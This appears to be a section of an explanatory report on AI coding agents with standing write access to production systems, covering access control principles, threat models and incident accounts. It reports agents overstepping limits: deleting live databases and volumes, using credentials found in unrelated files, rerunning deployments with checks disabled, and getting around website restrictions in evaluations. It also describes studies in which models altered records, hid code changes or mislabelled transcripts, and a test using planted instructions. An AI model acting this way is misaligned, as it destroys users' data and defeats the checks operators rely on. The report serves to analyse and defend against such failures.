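The better-known estimates by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measure something different. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The five hours indicate how difficult the tasks are, and the model may need far less time.

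Agents also stop on their own, usually to ask something. In Anthropic's data, 12 per cent of these stops were requests for missing credentials or access, and another 11 per cent were for approval or confirmation. If a team supplies credentials in advance, the agent stops less often, but people also have fewer chances to ask why it needs the access.

The published figures probably understate how long agents now run unattended. They end in June 2026, and the Anthropic and OpenAI studies cover only interactive use, not headless runs. In August Anthropic described leaving newer models to work for hours on large tasks, and reported that Nuro, a self-driving company, had research agents working overnight. It gave no figures for how common such runs are.

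### Hard cases

A chat assistant connected to the order database through a read-only account cannot alter an order, whatever mistakes the model makes. If it gives a wrong sales figure, the harm comes only when a manager acts on it, as with any chatbot. But the assistant can still expose customers' addresses, especially if it can also post to Slack. Anthropic argues that companies can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that writes to production. That seems right, provided they check what else the agent is connected to.

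An agent confined to a throwaway container, an isolated environment that the provider deletes afterwards, differs from other agent processes only in lacking credentials. It can destroy everything in the container without the shop losing anything. claude.ai runs its code in such a container. The protection weakens once someone puts a live token inside, and connectors can bypass it altogether. In Anthropic's cloud tasks, connector traffic goes through Anthropic's servers, so the container's network restrictions don't apply to it. An agent that can't reach most of the internet may still be able to close tickets in the shop's live queue.

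An alert can start an agent without any human action. The last person involved may be whoever saved the prompt months earlier. Anthropic states that a saved prompt "can't act as approval or consent" for what the agent does during the run, and its system labels the alert's text as untrusted data. A Slack message usually comes from a person, but that person may not know that it starts an agent. For example, Cursor can start one whenever somebody posts in a connected public channel.

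How much such an agent can do to production depends on whether it can only propose changes or also deploy them. Pertschuk, Kaplan and Ma describe in *Build agents that run automatically* how Cursor handles its own incidents. A PagerDuty alert starts an agent, which reads the logs through an MCP server, looks for recent code changes and sends the on-call engineers a pull request with a proposed fix. If the agent can't write anything else, production doesn't change until somebody accepts the fix, much as with a chatbot's suggestion. But Cursor also has an automation that approves low-risk pull requests without a human reviewer. If a team used both, and let approved changes merge and go live automatically, an agent could change the live service without anyone reviewing the change.

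## Standing write access and the threat model that follows

An agent that responds to an alert at three in the morning needs a credential that already works, because nobody is awake to issue one. Teams that run agents unattended therefore have a reason to give them standing access, which is permission that stays in force between tasks. The alternative is just-in-time access, which a system grants for one task and then withdraws. Badman and Kosinski explain in *What is just-in-time access?*, an IBM guide, that limiting access involves both what a user can reach and how long the user keeps the permission.

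With standing write access, an agent can change live data at any hour, even when it has no task that requires it. Access can be standing without allowing writes, as with a read-only database password that never expires, and a token that lets the agent change orders for only twenty minutes gives write access that isn't standing. If the online shop's agent gets a new one-hour token every hour, and nothing checks that it still has work to do, its access is standing in practice even though each token expires quickly.

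A process's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it holds. Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. It says better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the potential damage keeps growing. By May 2026 it was routinely giving Claude enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service, access it would have refused outright a year earlier.

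### Whose authority the agent uses

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) define a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore the unit of accountability. A coding agent can act with the identity of the developer using it, through a service account that several programs share, or as a principal of its own.

| Principal | What the log shows | How to cut the agent off |
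|---|---|---|
| The developer's login | The developer's name, whoever acted | Cancel the developer's credential, which may lock the developer out too |
| A shared service account | The account's name, but not which program acted or for whom | Cancel the shared credential, which stops everything else that uses it |
| The agent's own identity | The agent's name and, ideally, the person it worked for | Cancel that identity alone |

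Giving the agent the developer's login takes the least work to set up. NIST's *Back to the Future* (2026), a post from the US standards agency, warns that an agent running under a local user account undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something. If orders are deleted from the shop's database and the log records a programmer's login, neither the programmer nor the shop can show whether the programmer or the agent deleted them.

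A shared account keeps the programmer's name out of the log, but its key is often old and widely copied. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with help from cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, warns that attackers can steal keys that organisations share among several agents or never change. People are also slower to revoke a shared key. An engineer who suspects one agent may hesitate to cancel a key that payment software also uses.

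Both documents recommend giving each agent its own identity. NIST adds that this identity should be bound to the user or system operating the agent, since otherwise the log could list an agent that nobody is responsible for. Anthropic does something similar in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. Each session gets a token with reduced permissions, and cancelling that token leaves the user's login intact.

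There is no settled standard for agent identity yet. Anthropic asks whether an agent should be a principal in its own right or an extension of its user, and suggests the answer may be a blend. NIST staff opened a public consultation in February 2026 with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* by Booth, Fisher and colleagues. The agency still invites comments on its NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. A separate identity mainly helps people trace and stop an agent, which can still delete as much as an administrator can if it has an administrator's permissions.

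### The confused deputy

When an agent works for one person with permissions that came from another, it can do things for the first person that the system would have refused to let them do directly. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

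A compiler at Tymshare had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

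Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own permission to write in the directory, and could not indicate which it was using. He also found that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong later, when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission.

The same thing can happen at the shop even if everyone is honest. A support worker who can't change orders files a ticket asking someone to remove a customer's duplicate orders. The agent reads the ticket and deletes them using a programmer's database password, so the database has no record of the support worker. The Australian Signals Directorate gives an example with a dishonest insider, who asks a patching agent to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions cover both. An agent may be harder to protect than the compiler,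 which received the file name in a fixed place. Requests from several people can reach a model as text in one context, and it may be unclear afterwards which request led to a tool call.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and permits its use. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, but the user had none for the billing records. Hardy argued that access lists, which record who may use each resource, do not solve the problem.

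A recent experiment suggests that access lists can stop unauthorized tool calls if the system checks enough. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) compared two ways to control an agent's tool calls, one built around capability-like handles and the other around an access list at a gateway. Both checked which principal was asking, which resource the call would actually affect, and whether any delegated permission was still in force. Both blocked all 18 scripted violations and completed all 25 legitimate tasks. The test set is small, and Liu's gateway tracked far more than the access lists Hardy had in mind. In both designs, a person's approval could not make up for a missing permission, so a support worker who clicked "allow" could not give the agent a right to delete orders.

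### Least privilege and permissions that linger

Least privilege is one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder recommend. Every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error, so the principle applies to a well-meaning agent as much as to an intruder. It also makes investigations easier, because fewer programs could have caused the harm.

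Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access. They advise being especially suspicious of designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a support agent whose permissions the system checks only at start-up. An attacker who takes over one of the agent's components could use the old "allow" decision to reach account functions that should need a fresh check.

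Least privilege is hard to apply to coding agents because people often don't know in advance what a task will need. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested this on coding tasks that mostly required a file or tool outside the obvious starting set. An agent limited to the starting set completed 21 per cent of the runs. With a fixed, broader list of permissions it completed 97 per cent, which helps to explain why teams grant too much access.

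Santos-Grueiro's alternative is PORTICO, a program that stands between the model and its tools. Someone first writes a contract for the task, listing what the agent may use from the start, what it may request and what it may never touch. In one example, an agent has to copy a timeout setting from one file to another. It starts with access to the first file and its tests, then requests the second file. PORTICO checks that the contract allows the request and issues a temporary handle for that file, which it cancels once the tests pass. To decide when the work is finished, PORTICO relies on events it can observe, such as tests it ran itself, and not on the model's report.

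The main experiment compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same permissions at the same times but never withdrew them. In ten runs, both versions finished the task and stayed within its scope. Once the agent no longer needed the file, the version without withdrawal still let it reread the file all ten times, while PORTICO refused every time. In six further cases, a language model used a temporary permission properly once and then received a planted instruction to use it again. All six harmful actions succeeded without withdrawal, and none did with PORTICO.

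These results follow almost directly from the design, since a system that never withdraws a permission will still honour it later. They confirm that PORTICO works as intended but do not estimate how often an agent would misuse an old permission, as Santos-Grueiro says. The tests were small, and PORTICO controls only calls that pass through it.

The completion figures may be more useful to a team considering such a system. On the tasks that failed under the narrowest set-up, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for the broad fixed list. In a supplementary test on real open-source projects, it completed 31 of 42, compared with all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some contracts withdrew access too early, and some models failed to request it again.

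PORTICO deals with permissions that linger within a single run. But a database password in the shop's settings file stays there after every run, and the next agent on that machine can use it for an unrelated task.

### Hard cases

If the shop's main branch deploys automatically, the agent's GitHub token is also a production credential. Someone searching the laptop for production credentials could easily overlook it because it doesn't work on the live servers. Gumbley and Ryan, in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, warn that developers' elevated privileges let a compromised assistant move from a local machine to production systems. The agent's access is standing even if the deployment pipeline's own credential lasts only minutes, and revoking the token doesn't remove code that is already live.

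The second case is a test environment that shares storage with production. The shop's test site has its own database but, to save money, loads product photos from the same storage as the live site. An agent with full control of the test site deletes photos that no test product uses, and those photos disappear from the live shop. The agent had standing write access to production, although nobody meant to grant it. Every setting it used had "test" in its name, so a reviewer reading the command could easily have made the same mistake.

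Write access to a ticket queue seems a minor risk when only people read the queue, since they can ignore a bad comment. The risk is more serious if another agent reads the queue and holds a database password. Anthropic came across this problem after the exercise in which a pasted prompt made Claude Code send out cloud credentials. Staff posted the prompt in Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Staff then added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

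Being able to post a comment that a second agent reads is a weaker form of write access than the repository token, because the agent may disregard the comment, whereas the pipeline installs any change it receives. Harm is therefore less likely, but the blast radius covers the worst that could happen, so it has to include whatever the second agent might do after reading the comment.

Finally, an agent may be able to open a file that contains a powerful credential. Even if the agent has read-only access to the file and no permission to use the credential, reading it is enough to gain write access, because the live system doesn't check who presents it. NIST warns that agents may find forgotten credentials, and at Anthropic an agent that hit a login error searched through settings for other tokens. Telling agents not to use such credentials may make this rarer, but it doesn't reduce the blast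 radius. To do that, the shop would have to move the credential out of the agent's reach or revoke it.

### Assets, routes and causes

A threat model for the shop starts with what the shop wants to protect. Saltzer and Schroeder sort violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use. Security engineers usually call the corresponding assets confidentiality, integrity and availability. For the order database, this means customers' addresses stay private, the orders are correct, and staff can access them. "Unauthorised" here means contrary to the wishes of whoever controls the information, so an agent's deletion can be a violation even though its credential allowed it.

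The agent can reach the database by calling an MCP server or by running a terminal command that uses a saved password. It can also reach the database indirectly, through code that the pipeline deploys or text that another agent acts on. A threat model that lists only the MCP servers would miss most of these routes.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The company's later article on containing Claude adds misuse by the user. The examples in the table are invented.

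| Cause | What happens | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager behaviour | The agent understands the goal but does more than the user authorised | Asked to speed up a report, it deletes old orders |
| Honest mistake | The agent misjudges what its action will affect | It deletes shared photos that it takes for test data |
| Prompt injection | Planted instructions divert the agent from its task | Text in a complaint leads it to export addresses |
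| Misaligned model | The model pursues a goal of its own | It creates a hidden account for later use |
| User misuse | A person directs the agent to do harm, carelessly or on purpose | A programmer has it skip a backup to save time |

The fourth cause, models pursuing goals of their own, has the least evidence. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it said it did not see this in practice, though it tests every release for it. The Australian Signals Directorate, however, says some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception. The balance among the other causes may also change as models improve. Anthropic finds that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

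It can be impossible to tell from the log which of these causes led to a delete command, because any of them can produce the same one. Anthropic blocks the action whatever its cause, which is sensible, but the causes still matter when a team chooses safeguards. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish protection against attackers from devices that merely prevent mistakes, and warn that the second kind has little value as protection if people can deliberately bypass it. A coding agent blurs that distinction because, without any aim of doing harm, it may treat a warning or a failed check as an obstacle to its task. Even a safeguard against its mistakes therefore has to be hard to get around.

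### What write access adds

An agent with read-only access mainly threatens confidentiality, though a badly written query might slow the database down. Write access also threatens the integrity of the orders. The shop would notice within minutes if the agent deleted the order table, but a changed tax rate on one order in fifty could spread into invoices and backups before anyone found it.

Write access can also let an agent extend its own permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a user named O'Hara, whose present permissions don't settle whether O'Hara could access a certain file, because O'Hara may be able to change the list of who has access, or change who controls that list. If the shop's agent can edit permission settings, its blast radius includes everything those settings could open. If it can edit the logs, it can remove the record of what it did. The Australian Signals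 Directorate recommends barring agents from editing either.

A leak can be harder to undo than a deletion. A shop can restore deleted orders from a good backup, but it can't take back customers' addresses that have reached a stranger. An agent that can read every customer record and send messages outside the company may therefore be more dangerous than one that can only change product descriptions.

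### An invented calculation

These figures are made up to show how the parts of the risk fit together. Suppose the shop's agents make 50,000 writes to production a year, and one write in 100,000 is a destructive error. The expected number of such errors is 0.5 a year. If errors are independent, the chance of a year without any is 0.99999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 39 per cent. Suppose also that the worst possible error, losing the whole order history, would cost £2 million.

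| Change | Writes a year | Expected errors | Chance of at least one | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 0.5 | 39% | £2 million |
| Half the error rate | 50,000 | 0.25 | 22% | £2 million |
| Half the time, half the writes | 25,000 | 0.25 | 22% | £2 million |
| Half the time, same writes | 50,000 | 0.5 | 39% | £2 million |

Halving the error rate halves the expected number of errors, but cutting the hours of open access by half has the same effect only if the agents also make half as many writes. If the shop simply closes access while they are idle, they make the same 50,000 writes and presumably the same errors. The shorter period still helps against other causes of harm, because a thief with a stolen token, or an agent running when it shouldn't, has fewer hours of access.

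The assumption of independence is doubtful, because agents that run the same model and read the same notes may repeat one another's mistakes. If errors always came in groups of five, the average would still be 0.5 a year, but the chance of any error in a year would fall to about 10 per cent, and a year with errors would have at least five. If errors are independent and the error rate halves while the number of writes doubles, the chance is still 39 per cent. The calculation doesn't cover deliberate attacks, because an attacker can choose the most damaging write instead of making a random one.

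None of the changes in the table affects the £2 million, because a single write can still destroy the whole order history. To lower that figure, the shop could give the agents a database account that can edit individual orders but can't delete tables, and cap the number of orders the account can change in a day. It could also protect backups with a credential the agents can't access.

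## Harm with no attacker: mistakes and overreach

An agent with standing write access can destroy production data while trying to do what its user asked. Companies and developers have described several such losses since 2025, none involving an attacker. In some, the agent misjudged what it was deleting; in others, it took a step nobody had authorised; and in the best documented case, it did both.

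### Telling a mistake from overreach

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour and has published examples from it. Some look like honest mistakes about what an action would affect, and in others the agent was plainly overeager.

One way to tell a mistake from overreach is to ask whether the user would still have objected if the agent had its facts right. If a programmer asks an agent to empty the test storage and it empties the live storage instead, that is a mistake, because the programmer objects only to the mix-up. An agent that finds an administrator's password and uses it to finish a task may have every fact right and still overreach, by doing something the user would have forbidden.

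The last column of this table applies that test to Anthropic's examples.

| Situation | What the agent did | Would the user object even if the agent had its facts right? |
|---|---|---|
| A user asked it to "clean up old branches" | Selected branches on the shared server by a name pattern and issued a command to delete them | Possibly, since the user may have meant only the copies on the laptop |
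| A user said "cancel my job" | Picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it | No, if the job was the user's |
| A login failed partway through a task | Searched settings files for other tokens | Probably, since the tokens may have been for other work |
| It needed to share a script for debugging | Prepared to post the script on an outside website | Probably, since the script may have been confidential |
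| A deployment failed a preliminary check | Repeated the command with the check turned off | Yes |

The deleted branches are the hardest case to classify because the request was so vague. Anthropic attributes one such deletion to a misinterpreted instruction, which sounds like a mistake, but still counts it as overeager. Its approval system treats anything the agent chose as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that rule, cancelling the wrong job is also overreach, because the user never named the job.

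Mistakes and overreach still need different remedies. Clearer names for live and test systems could prevent many mistakes, but they would do little to stop an agent from turning off a failed check, since that agent already has the information it needs.

### Replit and Kiro in 2025

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, which sells AI tools for building software, reportedly deleted a company's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the agent apologised for a "catastrophic failure on my part". The deletion was overreach because of the freeze, even if the agent misunderstood what the database was. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the case is mainly of historical interest.

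Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a disruption in mid-December 2025 that involved Kiro, a coding agent it also sells to customers. Four people familiar with the matter described it in the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Engineers let Kiro change a system that shows customers what they are spending, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

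Amazon replied on 20 February 2026 that the cause was "user error", a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). The event affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon had already told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". After the event, it made peer review mandatory for production access.

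In its reply, Amazon doesn't dispute most of the story, including that Kiro chose to delete the environment. It calls the interruption brief but doesn't say how long it lasted. Neither account mentions lost data, so the known harm was the downtime. Both accounts also omit the engineers' exact instructions, so it is hard to say whether Kiro exceeded its authority. If the engineers told it to solve the problem however it could, it may only have misjudged the effects of the deletion.

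The two sides also disagree about a second incident. Employees described at least two production outages involving AI tools, and three of them linked the earlier one to Amazon Q Developer, an older assistant. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. So a second event seems to have happened, and the dispute is about which part of the company it affected.

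In March Amazon published another correction, about outages of its shopping site. It said that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. By Amazon's account, an engineer in that one incident followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, so the tool acted as a chatbot and a person made the change. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, was unimpressed by the two corrections and wrote that Amazon's communications had moved from "informing" to "coping".

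### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account of an incident at the company on Friday 24 April 2026. A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which the company's host, Railway, stores a database.

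The agent needed a token to do this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent sent a single request, and in nine seconds Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the production database, without asking for confirmation.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the missing data.

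Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, that PocketOS has all its data back. Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. The three months of bookings were therefore not lost, and the lasting harm was the disruption and the work of rebuilding.

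When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If that is accurate, it made an honest mistake about the volume. But nobody had asked it to delete a staging volume either, and the token it used was meant for something else. The deletion would have been unauthorised even if it had affected only staging, and the mistake turned it into an emergency.

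Crane calls the agent's answer a confession, which gives it too much weight. A model produces an explanation the way it produces any other text, from what is in its context, which by then included the founder's question. The answer fits the other evidence, but it isn't an independent record of what led to the deletion. It also cites a rule against destructive "git commands" (git tracks versions of code). The agent deleted the data through a web request to the host, so on a strict reading that rule didn't apply.

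Later reports differ on what access the agent had. Smith's *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) states that the agent found and used an AWS key. This is almost certainly wrong, because the founder and the host both describe a Railway token. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS let the agent operate with production-level access. The token did give it that access, but by Crane's account nobody at PocketOS knew. Railway (2026) describes the credential as a long-lived, account-wide token that the agent found on a developer's machine.

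The founder and the host also disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane says every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and says a project token can be narrowed to a single environment. But Abdelwahab admits that the set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access.

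A narrower token might not have saved the database. The limits Abdelwahab describes restrict where these tokens work, not which operations they permit. If PocketOS needed to manage the web addresses of its live service, it would have needed a production token, which could presumably have deleted the production volume too.

The PocketOS agent used a token in a file to contact Railway directly rather than through MCP, and it could have done the same with Railway's MCP server installed. Railway recommends the server as a safer route for agents because it issues short-lived tokens and offers a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab even says that an agent using it cannot "go rogue", but these protections don't apply to an agent that bypasses the server.

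### The July 2026 database loss

On 28 July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 was repairing the structure of a live database for a developer's personal project. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the developer had given it access to production. The agent used Prisma, a database management tool, to compare two versions of the structure. For this, Prisma can use a "shadow" database, a disposable copy in which it works out the changes. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead of a disposable one, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables.

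The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, also reported that backups saved only part of the data. The story rests on the developer's own Reddit posts, but the technical explanation is plausible. Prisma confirms that its tool wipes the shadow database without asking at the start of every run, and warns users in its documentation not to enter the same address for the main and shadow databases.

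This is the clearest honest mistake among the public cases. The developer had authorised both the repair and the access, and nothing would have gone wrong if the database had been disposable. The command also looked like a planning step, so a person reading it might well have approved it. Two days after the loss, Madden (2026) presented a new version of the tool, without a shadow database or reset command, in the Prisma post *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*.

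PocketOS may have been lucky that its agent deleted a whole volume, because an agent that deletes only the tables can do more lasting damage. A customer who had lost tables asked for the same kind of recovery on Railway's support forum, in a thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The customer was told that the two situations were very different, because Railway keeps a snapshot of deleted volumes.

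Other companies' models have reportedly caused similar losses. *Critical Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a session with Antigravity, Google's coding agent, running Gemini 3.1 Pro. The user was trying to fix an administrator's login and found the database empty. The agent said it had deleted all the tables while trying to reset a password, and here, too, the only account of the cause came from the model. The user had only a few active clients and had to recover their information by hand.

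### Files on a developer's own machine

In September 2026, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The files were on a developer's own computer, not a production system, and no customer depended on them. The agent needed no credential beyond the user's own account.

However, the cause seems to have been much like the shared storage problem. *When an AI agent gets filesystem access* (claudenews, 2026), an anonymous comment on the case, discusses Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to files kept elsewhere. An agent that deletes a test folder containing a junction may follow the junction and delete the real files. The commenter argues that many developers wouldn't think of this unless it had already happened to them.

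Two other losses of local files had different causes. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the harness had switched to an older model, Opus 4.8, before two variables clashed and the agent deleted the directory. The switch may have contributed, and the user's model selection would not have shown which model was running.

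### Who is to blame

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway for the PocketOS loss, but many people online blamed him. Baba Aissa (2026) took the headline *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") from that reaction.

The argument for blaming operators such as PocketOS is that they decide where to keep their credentials. PocketOS left a powerful token where an agent could read it and had no recent backup outside Railway. Amazon made much the same argument about its own engineers when it blamed the Kiro disruption on a misconfigured role. This argument is useful in practice because operators can change these things at once. But operators can only manage risks they know about, and Crane says PocketOS would never have stored the token if Railway had made clear what the token could do.

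Railway's defence is that it received a valid request and carried it out. Abdelwahab explains that customers' scripts and deployment pipelines depend on this behaviour, and that the system can't tell whether a script or an agent sent the request. This is a fair reason not to make a person confirm every deletion, but it doesn't explain why customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website and couldn't undo one made by a direct request. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to direct requests, and Tom's Hardware reads Railway's post as an admission of some culpability.

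Cursor sold the harness that ran the command. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, in which the company promises guardrails that can stop actions that would destroy production environments. He also cites a case from December 2025, when a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug after an agent ignored an instruction to stop. The harness could have stopped the request simply because it was explicitly a request to delete a volume and the user hadn't asked for any deletion. In Cursor's defence, the request identified the volume by a string of characters, and nothing in it showed that the volume held live data.

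Crane left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later post. The straightforward case against Anthropic is that its model chose every step and PocketOS had paid for the most capable version. Anthropic can reply that it publishes evidence of overeager behaviour and recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure, so customers shouldn't rely on the model's judgement alone. But a warning only helps people who read and understand it, and Abdelwahab notes that many people now come to Railway through an agent, with a much wider range of experience than the platform was designed for.

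The PocketOS loss required an agent that tried to delete data, a token it could read, permissions that covered the volume, and a host that deleted immediately. Had any of these been missing, the database would have survived that afternoon. Each party can therefore truthfully say that another could have prevented the loss, but that doesn't absolve it of responsibility. Railway could fix its part for every customer at once, which seems a good reason to expect more of hosts, but only the operator can find the old tokens on its own machines.

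The same reasoning weakens Amazon's statement to the Financial Times that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". The misconfigured role explains why the deletion was possible, but not why anything tried to delete the environment. Excess permissions can go unnoticed for years if nobody uses them, and an agent that looks for other ways to finish a task is probably more likely to find them. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures, and other companies haven't published any that would settle the question.

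### Why the cases don't give a failure rate

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. The cases aren't limited to coding agents, and Cyera sells software for controlling agents, so it benefits from a large number. Even a perfect list of failures wouldn't show how often agents fail, because nobody publishes how many of their production actions go well.

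By August 2026, Atlassian's users alone were making roughly 1.6 million writes through its MCP server every working day. Spread evenly over 24 hours, that is about 18 a second, or 188 in around ten seconds. This doesn't show that agents are safe, because most of those writes changed a ticket and could never have destroyed a database. The useful comparison would be with actions that could have caused a serious loss, but there is no count of those either.

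The public cases are also unrepresentative. News coverage favors dramatic failures, such as a nine-second deletion followed by a written apology, over successful repairs. But companies have reasons to keep their failures quiet. Amazon's review of the Kiro incident was internal, and the public learned of the disruption because employees spoke to a newspaper. An agent that slowly corrupts records may cause a loss that nobody traces back to it.

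For the same reason, the cases cannot be used to rank the models. Claude appears in most of them, but Claude Code also accounts for 83 per cent of the public code contributions that Amplifying could attribute to an agent. A widely used model would appear often even if it made errors less often than other models. The developer who lost 22 tables complained that weaker models had never wiped the database. This is weak evidence at best, because an error that happens once in a thousand sessions will usually not appear in the first fifty.

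There is no good comparison with people either. Engineers made destructive mistakes in production long before they had agents, and showing that agents are worse would require error rates for people and agents doing similar work with similar access. A single case can still show that a route to harm exists. The PocketOS incident showed that a token meant for web addresses could delete a live database, and Railway changed its system without waiting for a failure rate.

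### Anthropic's tests and monitoring

Developers' own tests report rates of destructive behaviour, but in artificial situations. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. In tests modelled on work in Claude Code, Mythos Preview behaved destructively 18 to 25 per cent of the time, compared with 40 to 48 per cent for Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case. The testers used "prefill", writing the beginning of the model's output for it, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use and the improvement between the models is more informative. Both models are older than the ones Anthropic now sells.

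Anthropic's automated monitoring produced much lower figures. It detected Mythos Preview getting around a restriction in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions (one in 10,000) and transferring data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002 per cent. Zhu and colleagues found that a request takes about nine model calls on average. If a completion means one call, fewer than one in 1,100 such requests would involve a circumvented restriction. That could still add up for a company with thousands of requests a day. The figures include only what the monitoring detected.

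Agents sometimes get around restrictions set by people who never agreed to deal with an agent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases on real websites, some run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, and reached data meant to require a token or a fee. It also got around limits on its web-fetching tool.

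Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House, but withheld many details to protect the organisations concerned, so outsiders cannot easily check that assessment. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. These cases were not failures of a customer's coding agent, but an agent that tries to get around a login page could plausibly do the same with a failed deployment check.

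Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the incidents during cybersecurity exercises it reported in July and September. In its September assessment, it called Claude's actions in those incidents misaligned, but noted that the models were always working on their assigned exercises. They did not hide evidence, and in some cases they tried to stop the task. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

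In a less reassuring follow-up test, researchers at Anthropic altered a transcript to include stronger signs that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real damage was now more likely, but took offensive action anyway. Honest mistakes should become less likely when the facts are clearer, so an honest mistake doesn't fully explain this behaviour.

None of this shows a model pursuing its own goal in production. The evidence for that comes from scenarios that researchers designed. In case studies by Anthropic, models altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. The researchers describe motives that include protecting another model and influencing an evaluation. These studies show that a model can behave this way under some conditions, but not how often it would in ordinary coding work. Monitoring of Mythos Preview found no overtly malicious actions or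 long-term strategic deception.

Anthropic still takes the possibility seriously, and its risk report on Mythos Preview is built around it. The report considers a model that uses its access to tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. For a team whose agent can write to production, the hidden code change is probably the most worrying of the experimental results. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes because the data was plainly missing. A well-hidden code change could go live without anyone noticing, and it would then be missing from any collection of public incidents.

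## Harm that comes from outside: planted instructions and compromised tools

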